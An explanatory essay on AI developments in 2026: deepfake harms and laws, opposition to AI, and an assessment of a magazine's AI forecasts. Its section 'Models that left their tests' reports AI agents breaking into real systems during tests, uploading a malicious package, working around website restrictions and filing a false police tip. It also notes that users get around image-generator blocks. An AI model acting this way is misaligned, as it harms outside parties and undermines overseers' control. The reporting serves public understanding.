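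## What harm do deepfakes do, and what has been done to stop them?

Deepfakes are hard to stop partly because anyone who downloads an open image generator can remove its safeguards, which has been possible since at least 2022. In its entry on weaponized deepfakes, the magazine warns of possibly permanent damage to society. Firth emphasized women as targets, and according to TechTarget, minority groups are also often targets.

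Labels and detectors can help against political deepfakes, because a faked campaign video mostly works only if voters believe it. But a faked nude hurts the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake, so these tools do little about sexual deepfakes.

### Why one photo is enough

The first deepfakes, in 2017, swapped one face for another. Their makers had to train a network on both people, which took hundreds of pictures and many hours of computing, so the victims were mostly celebrities. Today's image generators have already learned what faces and bodies look like from huge collections of photos. They need only a single portrait of a person and can invent the rest, including the body. One trained model serves millions of users and makes each new image with a few seconds of computing. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes "nudifier" sites, which make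 clothed people look naked, offer the first few pictures for free and require only an email address.

Nobody has a good count of deepfakes online. Fortune (2025) cites a security firm's estimate that the number rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth near 900%. These figures are inconsistent, because a sixteenfold rise in two years is a fourfold rise, or 300% growth, per year. The 8 million figure is also probably a projection rather than a count, since a UK government page had given it as a projection early in 2025.

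### Who the targets are

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about sexual deepfakes, and 2.2% said they had been victims. The child-safety organization Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said the same. The two surveys differ too much to show a trend. Both probably miss some victims, since people don't always find out that someone has made a deepfake of them.

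Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 50 "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That is roughly one woman in six, compared with about one man in 110. The headline figure covers very different situations, and one MEP can appear in several rows:

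| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, still online | 8 |
| A page about the MEP that links to tools for making such images | 22 |
| Another active result, such as source photos or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that has been taken down | 26 |

All eight MEPs in the first row are women, and they make up about 3% of the women in the parliament. The last row is the best evidence here of lasting damage, because a search for the politician's name still brings up the site, even though the authorities have seized it. The audit supports the claim about women, but its results aren't broken down by ethnicity, so they can't be used to test the claim about minority groups.

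### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can post on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to people's photos by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

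The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images over a slightly longer period, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, so the 23,000 figure rests on about 100 images. That gives a sampling error of roughly 20% either way, which hardly makes the finding less serious. But Vergnolle (2026) overstates the estimate in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* by writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate isn't a minimum, and a sexualized image of someone who looks like a child may not meet the legal definition.

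Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that some requests came from adults who wanted their own pictures undressed for publicity. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors.

People could be victims without using X because, as the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS, anyone can post a picture of someone else. Fugardi's *How Grok’s Deepfake Technology Is Being Weaponized Against Women Online* describes sexualized images that Grok made of Renee Good's dead body on the day an immigration agent killed her in Minneapolis.

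On 8 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, after which the images became less common but did not stop, according to *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem*. Indicator had predicted that the fad would end, which may explain part of the drop. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that people were still making such images with Grok and that its website hosted dozens of them. The companies did not answer questions about the images but removed them soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

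The legal consequences have been slow. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January, and a class action followed in California in March. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

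The European Commission had not decided its own case by early December either. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### The election forecast that failed

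MIT Technology Review predicted that AI-generated disinformation would be everywhere in the 2024 elections. In *What's next for AI in 2025* (2025), the magazine admitted that it "got it wrong" and that political deepfakes were "thin on the ground".

Other researchers found much the same. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some of these were parodies, and others were translations of candidates' own speeches. They thought a cheap fake made without AI would have worked equally well in most of the deceptive cases.

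A few cases were closer to what the magazine had feared. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording appeared of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. The party lost a close race, but nobody has established that the recording was the reason. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won with 63%. Her landslide is little evidence of what the same video could do in a close race, particularly if it came out the evening before the vote, too late for a correction.

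The forecast also covered only lies told to voters. Sexual deepfakes can change elections too, by leading women to leave politics or never enter it, and a count of viral fakes would not measure that effect.

### Do fakes change beliefs?

In experiments, deepfakes deceive people, though not much more than older kinds of fake. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger invented scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them to over 5,000 Americans in deepfake videos, audio or text. More than 40% believed the video, but the text and audio were about as convincing.

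Deepfakes may leave more people uncertain than deceived. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed some 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. About one in six were deceived and about a third were unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Politicians can exploit such doubts by dismissing real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had watched a video of it. The experiments predate the newest video generators, so real videos may now be easier to dismiss.

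Warnings only partly prevent the harm deepfakes do. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime, and warned some of them beforehand that this particular video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. An "AI-generated" label can therefore leave some of the harm in place even when viewers read and believe it.

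All these experiments measured reactions within minutes or so of a single exposure. The entry's suggestion of permanent damage to society is about the effects of years of exposure, which nobody has tested.

### Detectors, watermarks and signatures

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. A 2024 review of 56 studies found that they told real from fake about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection software works less well outside the laboratory. When Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, the scores were 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Detectors learn the traces that known generators leave, so they can miss fakes from new generators, which leave different traces.

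A watermark avoids this problem by adding a trace on purpose. In a simple version, the generator makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker, following a secret pattern w of +1s and −1s. To check an image x, the detector subtracts the average brightness and calculates

score = (1/N) · Σ wᵢxᵢ

If the image has a million pixels that typically differ from the average by 50 levels, an unmarked image will have a score with a magnitude of around 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. The invisible watermark adds 1 to the score, twenty times as much. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use neural networks to make the mark survive cropping and compression. But running the image through a second generator can repaint the pixels and remove the mark, and people with an open model can choose not to add one.

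Signed provenance records start from the genuine picture instead:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer or the device.
3. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a public key. An editing program can add its own signed entry for each change.

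A valid record is strong evidence of where a file came from, but the lack of one means very little, because most genuine photos have none and a screenshot removes it. Platforms also fail to use the information they have. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which labeled only about 30% of them.

The EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

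### Removal within 48 hours

For sexual images, lawmakers have relied more on removal. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to delete such images and copies of them within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that part. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May and takes complaints about missed deadlines (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In June the Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a "flurry" of prosecutions under the law and questions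 some of them.

If an image gets half its views on the first day and half of the remainder on the second, three-quarters of its views come before the 48-hour deadline, even if the victim complains as soon as it is posted.

In Britain, sharing a sexual deepfake has been a crime since January 2024, and making or requesting one since February 2026. Platforms there also have 48 hours to remove an image once it is reported. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such images from spreading. One existing method is StopNCII, a free service that computes a fingerprint of an image on the victim's device, so that participating platforms can block copies without receiving the picture. This works well for a leaked photo but less well for deepfakes, because a harasser can generate a new image with a new fingerprint in seconds.

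### The European ban on nudifiers

The EU has no fixed deadline for removal, but it has banned nudification tools since 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* lists three prohibited acts: selling an AI system meant for making such images, selling one without reasonable safeguards against making them, and using one to make them. The second prohibition covers general chatbots such as Grok. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

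*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. Most only ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

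Strictly, that test doesn't prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture doesn't exist. But a site that accepts any realistic photo probably doesn't check for consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test with real photos that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

One day is also too short to judge the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that the ban works best on companies within Europe's legal reach. Regulators can put pressure on the businesses that the other sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites use Cloudflare and Google services, and that the company behind one was advertising on Meta. On the ban's first day, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps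 starts to apply* announced formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta.

### Is political will all that is missing?

Grok is the best example for Firth's view that guardrails are easy to build and only political will is missing. One company ran the model and published the pictures, and their number fell sharply after a single restriction. The company could easily have afforded a larger safety team.

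But lawmakers have shown more will to act than Firth acknowledges. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Writing a good law is also difficult. Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the ban, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Masnick has no sympathy for xAI or such apps, but thinks the company is right because the law is so broad.

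Firth is partly right to dismiss European rules as meaningless in global terms. The EU accounted for 6.3 million of the ten sites' 38 million visits in October, so even perfect enforcement there would leave five-sixths of the traffic. But European regulators can fine X, an American company, on its worldwide revenue if they finish their investigations.

Technical safeguards are also harder than Firth suggests. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Koever notes that users have found ways around the blocks. Open models are even harder to safeguard, and at least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined send photos to what they describe as Alibaba's Qwen. Under the new EU rules, according to Koever, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This means the original developer isn't blamed for every misuse, but the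 authorities have to find whoever altered the model, and that person may be running it at home.

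## Who opposes AI, and what have they achieved?

Firth blames weak safeguards on a lack of political will. The magazine's entry on resistance covers opponents of AI, who are trying to build that will, though more often over jobs or data centers than over deepfakes.

AI malaise is far more common than activism. Nordrum described it to TechTarget as "the mass feeling" of being overwhelmed and underwhelmed by AI at the same time. Some people go further and quietly withdraw. A Pennsylvanian quoted on Willison's weblog intends to become "AI Amish", which means also giving up the internet and living roughly as people did in 1980. Nordrum thinks the malaise may be a phase in which people "fall a little bit out of love" with AI until it works better.

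Malaise is harder to observe than protest. The number of AI users in the US is rising quickly, which suggests that "checking out" doesn't mean giving up AI. Most of the malaise is probably among people who keep using it without much enthusiasm.

### Residents against data centers

People who live near planned data centers have won some of the clearest victories, and their campaigns began before the AI boom. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes a campaign against a huge Meta data center in Zeewolde, in the Netherlands. The local council approved the project in December 2021. Within months, the national government paused new data centers of that size, a party opposed to the project won the local elections, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022. The Netherlands now allows data centers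 above 70 megawatts at only two designated sites.

OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after Meta withdrew, so people can clearly fight a data center without having any opinion about chatbots.

Stopping one project doesn't necessarily stop the industry from growing. Apple abandoned an €850 million data center in Ireland in 2018 after three years of planning disputes. Other companies kept building, and data centers' share of the country's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024.

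According to Waging Nonviolence, which supports campaigns against data centers, local victories that stopped or delayed them in the US cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025. That figure is more likely the planned value of the projects. If a $1 billion project starts a year late, the company loses roughly a year's return on the money, or $100 million at 10%. If a town rejects the project, the company can often build it somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center called Project Blue, partly because of its water use. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and continued the project outside the city.

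The same article counts at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, published the same count for the period up to March 2025, so the number is probably higher now.

Opponents nearly won a temporary statewide ban on large new data centers in Maine, where the legislature passed the bill in April 2026 but the governor vetoed it.

Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a data center and spreads the cost over a million households. Each household pays $500 plus interest over the life of the lines, even if nobody in it uses AI. If the data center pays for the lines instead, the households owe nothing for them, so local opposition can lead to better terms even when it doesn't stop construction.

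The movement includes people from both parties. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering of nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists in Virginia, and The New Republic found the coalition at a New Jersey protest "maddeningly hard to read". This mix of supporters has made the movement difficult for politicians to ignore. According to *AI and Its Discontents* (Dispatches, 2026), President Trump's plan of March 2026 made some concessions on child safety and electricity prices, but it also sought to speed up data center construction and override state regulation of AI.

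Some officials and investors say China is behind the protests. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that OpenAI found a cluster of accounts from China that spread messages against data centers on social media. The accounts may well be real, but that doesn't show they persuaded anyone. ZNetwork's *The fight against data centers*, which sympathizes with the protesters, calls the resistance largely organic, with no central organization or party coordinating it. To show that China mattered much, investigators would need evidence that the messages reached the towns before opposition grew there.

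### Contracts, lawsuits and marches

Workers have mostly sought a say in how their employers use AI. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses at private hospitals in New York City went on strike over pay, staffing, safety and other issues. According to their union, the contracts that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. Such safeguards bind only the hospitals that signed the contracts, but nurses can enforce them without waiting for a law.

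Artists and authors want to control the use of their work in AI training and to be paid for it. Musicians, writers and other artists campaigned for more than a year against a British government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for that plan, but it did not adopt the rule the artists wanted instead, so they have not yet gained a right to payment.

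In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay American authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. Anthropic is therefore paying for how it got its copies, and under that ruling AI companies can still buy a book once and train on it without asking the author.

Parents have focused on companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the startup Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot, killed himself. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. A settlement sets no legal precedent, so other families still can't be sure a court would hold a chatbot's maker responsible.

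Campaigners against advanced AI have the fewest clear results. Groups such as PauseAI want companies to stop developing systems that people may be unable to control. In February 2026 a few hundred people marched through the part of London where OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have offices, but none of the companies stopped development. Some AI companies and their staff have since called for a slower pace, and a bill to ban superintelligence is before Congress, but it is hard to trace either to the march.

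The difference probably comes largely from what each group can withhold. A town can refuse a permit, nurses can stop working, and authors can sue over their copyrights, but a person who fears superintelligence usually has nothing that an AI company needs. *The AI Resist List* sorts movements by which of nine "pillars" of the industry they pressure, including data, funding and data centers.

### What the surveys asked

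Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February about their attitudes to AI and their use of it. 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Another 31% expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 13% were unsure (Salon, 2026).

Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than two to one, but they are not a majority. The headline of AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026) also suggests a larger change than the evidence supports. In a 2024 Pew survey that asked about AI's impact on the United States, about 35% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one. The wording differed slightly, but if the two questions are comparable, opinion was already negative in 2024 and has since become a little worse.

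Chatbot use changed more. In 2024, 33% of adults said they had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026, 49% said they used them. The 2024 wording also covered people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, so the change in wording is unlikely to explain the increase.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March opposed an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup worded the two questions similarly, and opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since it first asked in 2001. According to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed data centers.

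The comparison doesn't show that people consider a data center more dangerous than a reactor. Most Americans have no reason to expect a nuclear plant nearby, but many have read about local data centers. A nuclear plant also supplies electricity, while a data center consumes it.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, a survey of its own staff and the US public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, which is some evidence against the idea that the public is skeptical only because it hasn't noticed how good AI has become.

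### Why people use what they dislike

National figures alone can't establish that the same people dislike AI and use it. The smallest possible overlap is

share who use it + share who expect harm − 100%

or zero if the result is negative. For Pew's figures, this gives:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect harm to society | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |

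At least one in seven young people must be both an AI user and a pessimist about AI, while among all adults the two groups could in theory be entirely separate. The real overlap is almost certainly larger, since it would be strange if the two groups overlapped as little as possible.

Such people aren't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose 100 people can each gain $10 by using AI, but each user costs everyone in the group 15 cents, perhaps through higher electricity prices or a flood of machine-written job applications. Anyone who stopped using it would give up $10 to save 15 cents. But when all 100 use it, each person gains $10 and loses $15, so they would all be right to dislike the result even as they keep using AI.

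This also helps explain why people organize against data centers more successfully than they boycott chatbots. A town that blocks a data center avoids the noise and keeps its water, and its residents can still use ChatGPT. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and still has to live with everyone else's use of AI.

A boycott can move users from one company to a competitor. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. After OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the tracking company Sensor Tower. At the same time, Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. Many of those who left ChatGPT evidently objected more to OpenAI's conduct than to chatbots in general.

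### Competing explanations for the dislike

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman names four causes: fear, the worsening of online services as companies seek more profit from their users, hostility to data centers, and resentment of the technology elite. The essay begins with students booing Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he praised AI in a graduation speech. Their reaction fits at least two of the causes, fear and resentment of the elite, since the graduates were about to look for jobs and Schmidt is very rich.

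Heaven's *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?* (2026) puts more of the blame on how insistently companies push AI on people. Newport's *Who Asked For This?* quotes a similar complaint from the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who thinks software companies used to find a need and fill it, but now expect customers to go along with whatever future the companies invent.

The surveys so far can't separate these explanations, but fairly simple studies could:

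- If fear for jobs is the main cause, translators and programmers should dislike AI more than plumbers of the same age, income and politics.
- If people resent having AI forced on them, a company could turn off the AI features in its email program for a random half of its users, then ask both halves what they think of AI.
- If they distrust the owners, they should be more favorable to the same chatbot when a university or public library runs it.
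- If data centers are the cause, attitudes to AI should worsen in towns where a company proposes one, compared with similar towns elsewhere.

The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% of Pew's respondents lacked confidence in companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. Distrust of the companies therefore can't fully explain opposition to AI, and a movement that wants regulation has to persuade people who trust the government even less.

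### Is the opposition mistaken or overstated?

Salon responds to pessimism about AI by arguing that it is "just a tool" whose effects depend on who uses it and how. That is a fair answer to people who think the technology itself is evil, but many opponents are objecting to who uses it and how. The argument also doesn't help a family whose electricity bill has gone up.

Tax revenue is a better argument for data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of them, and they supply more than a third of the county's general fund. Without them, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. But a town that offers large tax breaks to attract a data center may get little revenue from it.

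Another reply is that active opponents are few. MediaCat's *AI-antipathy is a platform problem* argues that they can harm AI-made products only on platforms such as Steam and TikTok, where a small group can target those products through comments and reporting features. Netflix told investors that 300 of its titles had used AI in production, apparently without much trouble. The argument is plausible for entertainment, but small groups can also be powerful at a council meeting or in court, as Zeewolde and the authors' settlement show.

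Some commentators have accused critics of not taking AI seriously enough. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* collects examples from early 2025, including a complaint that Senator Bernie Sanders had mentioned AI only once on social media. By late 2026 Sanders was sponsoring the bill to ban superintelligence, so the criticism no longer applies to him. It still applies to anyone who thinks AI is useless, a view that is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will take people's jobs.

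### Attitudes in Asia

Heaven cites a Stanford report in which more than half of people worldwide said AI products made them nervous. Opinions on the benefits vary widely by country. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the US.

Ipsos recruits its respondents online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia they are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the true gap may be smaller. But sampling probably doesn't explain all of it. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of people in South Korea, where nearly everyone is online. One possible reason for the gap is that many people in South Korea and China associate new technology with decades of rising incomes,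 but neither survey tested this.

Workers can organize against AI when their jobs are at stake, even where the public favors it. In January 2026 Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter its workplaces without an agreement between the company and its workers.

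## How good have the magazine's past lists been, and what did this one miss?

The magazine's earlier predictions make it easier to judge whether it picked the right ten entries. Each January its AI team makes a few predictions for the year ahead and grades the previous year's. Of its nine predictions for 2024 and 2025, the team counted seven as right, one as partly right and one as wrong.

### The magazine's marks for itself

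MIT Technology Review graded its 2024 predictions in January 2025 and its 2025 predictions a year later, in *What's next for AI in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Prediction | Verdict | The magazine's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Customized chatbots | Right | They turned into what everyone now calls agents |
| 2024 | Generative video | Right | OpenAI and Google DeepMind released video models within a week of each other |
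| 2024 | Robots that can do more kinds of task | Right | Robotics was benefiting from progress in language models |
| 2024 | AI election disinformation everywhere | Wrong | Political deepfakes were rare |
| 2025 | Generated virtual worlds | Right | Genie 3 and Marble |
| 2025 | Language models that reason | Right | They became the standard way to solve hard problems |
| 2025 | A boom in AI for science | Right | OpenAI set up a science team |
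| 2025 | AI companies closer to national security | Right | OpenAI's deal with the defense startup Anduril |
| 2025 | Real competition for Nvidia | Partly right | China was investing heavily in chips, but Nvidia still dominated |

The team graded itself a little generously. It counted agents as a success for its customized chatbots prediction, but those chatbots only answer questions, and agents are a somewhat different technology. It based its verdict on robots on progress in research, which isn't the same as robots doing more tasks.

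OpenAI's deal with Anduril can't count as evidence that the prediction came true, because it was announced in December 2024 and the team mentioned it when making the prediction. The prediction was still right, because in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Breakthroughs that did and didn't break through

The older list, 10 Breakthrough Technologies, has had some excellent picks. The 2013 edition included deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, but also Baxter, a factory robot whose maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018. In Science Friday's *The Breakthrough Technologies To Watch In 2025* (2025), Nordrum gives cheap military drones as an example of a successful pick, since they went on to shape wars around the world.

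In the WEMU radio interview *Will these tech trends take off in 2026?*, Nordrum reviewed three picks from 2025. The Vera Rubin Observatory opened as planned and photographed millions of galaxies in a single image. Robotaxis spread to more cities. Pills that reduce the methane in cows' burps had a setback after some farmers raised safety concerns. The host called two out of three "not bad", but the list had ten picks, and these were only the three that Nordrum had discussed on the program a year earlier.

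The good record is partly due to how the staff choose, since a technology that has already passed its hardest test is fairly likely to succeed. Nordrum told Science Friday that the staff look for technologies having a "breakthrough moment", such as passing a regulatory milestone or working in a demonstration plant, and then vote. Lenacapavir, an HIV drug on the 2025 list, had already succeeded in two large trials, and US regulators approved it for prevention that June.

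This approach risks leaving out something that is about to succeed. Useful AI agents were among the near misses for 2025 that Firth discussed at the SXSW conference, according to eWeek's *MIT’s Top 10 Breakthrough Tech for 2025* (2025). The AI team also left agents out of its own 2025 predictions, but because they were too obvious.

### An entry rewritten as a forecast

The April list is harder to judge than either of these because none of its entries comes with a probability, a date or a test. That is partly excusable in a list about what matters "Right Now". But Nordrum told TechTarget that making such lists forces the staff to think about what will have the highest impact, and Firth said at SXSW that the magazine informs people "so you can plan for what is going to happen next". To plan, readers need some idea of how likely each thing is.

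Without probabilities for the entries, nobody can tell whether a list was bad or just unlucky. If the editors were 80% sure of each entry, they should expect two of the ten to fail, and all ten would come true only about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If they were 99% sure of each, two failures would reflect badly on their judgment.

Chen's claim that China's turn to open models will not be reversed could become a forecast like this (the 70% is only an example):

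There is a 70% chance that, on 31 December 2027, at least four of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax will let anyone download the weights of their strongest language model.

The forecast needs a rule for "strongest", such as the highest score on a named public index among models the company has sold for at least 90 days. The 90 days allow for a company that sells a model first and releases it openly soon after. "Four of five" allows one exception, which seems wise because Alibaba withheld its largest model in 2025. A looser forecast, that Chinese companies will keep releasing open models, would come true even if all five released small models and kept their better ones closed. Chen rules out that reversal.

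A common way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not):

- if it happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it doesn't: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. One question proves very little, but three for each of the ten entries would make 30, enough to notice serious overconfidence.

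Even a perfect score would cover only the subjects on the list, so comparing the list with what others included helps show what the editors missed.

### Two other lists for 2026

Lists from Gartner and Microsoft overlap with the magazine's. Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, published its *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2026* in October 2025. Its list includes teams of agents, AI in robots and other machines, and ways to prove where digital content came from. Microsoft published seven trends in *What's next in AI* that December, and expects AI to generate hypotheses and help run experiments.

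The magazine's more distinctive choices concern power. Neither company has an entry on protesters, women targeted by deepfakes, or generals who take advice from chatbots. Gartner's closest match to the China entry is "geopatriation", which means moving data from global cloud services to local ones because of political risk. The difference in audience probably explains most of this, since a company choosing software has little use for an account of the protests against it.

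But both business lists include safeguards for AI agents, which the magazine's ten entries lack. Gartner recommends security products that watch for rogue actions by a company's own AI agents, and Microsoft argues that agents need protections much like those for human staff. Heaven did worry about safety in the entry on agent orchestration, but no entry was devoted to whether AI companies can control their own systems, which was arguably the main question in AI by the autumn.

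### Models that left their tests

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's announcement of the attack was the first of several such disclosures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Gizmodo suggests that these hacks might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't announced its own less than two weeks before Anthropic's first report.

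Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

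Better isolation would have prevented the damage in Anthropic's four cases, so they are partly ordinary security failures, but it would not have changed what the models attempted. In October Anthropic described further cases, some from everyday internal use. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction on a real website instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

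The companies slowed down a little. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some training, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes OpenAI's changes to its testing and monitoring as the least the company could do.

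OpenAI also has a written policy to "halt further development" of any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The agents used at least one unknown flaw against Hugging Face. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the policy now applied, but it didn't answer. OpenAI could reasonably say no, because one break-in isn't "many", but it would be interpreting a rule that restricts its own work.

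### Who should slow AI down?

In late July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, soon had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies might each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, but only if someone can detect the racing.

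Detection is hardest between countries. In *The AI slowdown is coming*, Hashim imagines the US and China each holding their models below a ceiling that rises as safety research advances. A formal treaty would need a technical way to verify compliance, and Hashim admits the whole idea may be naive.

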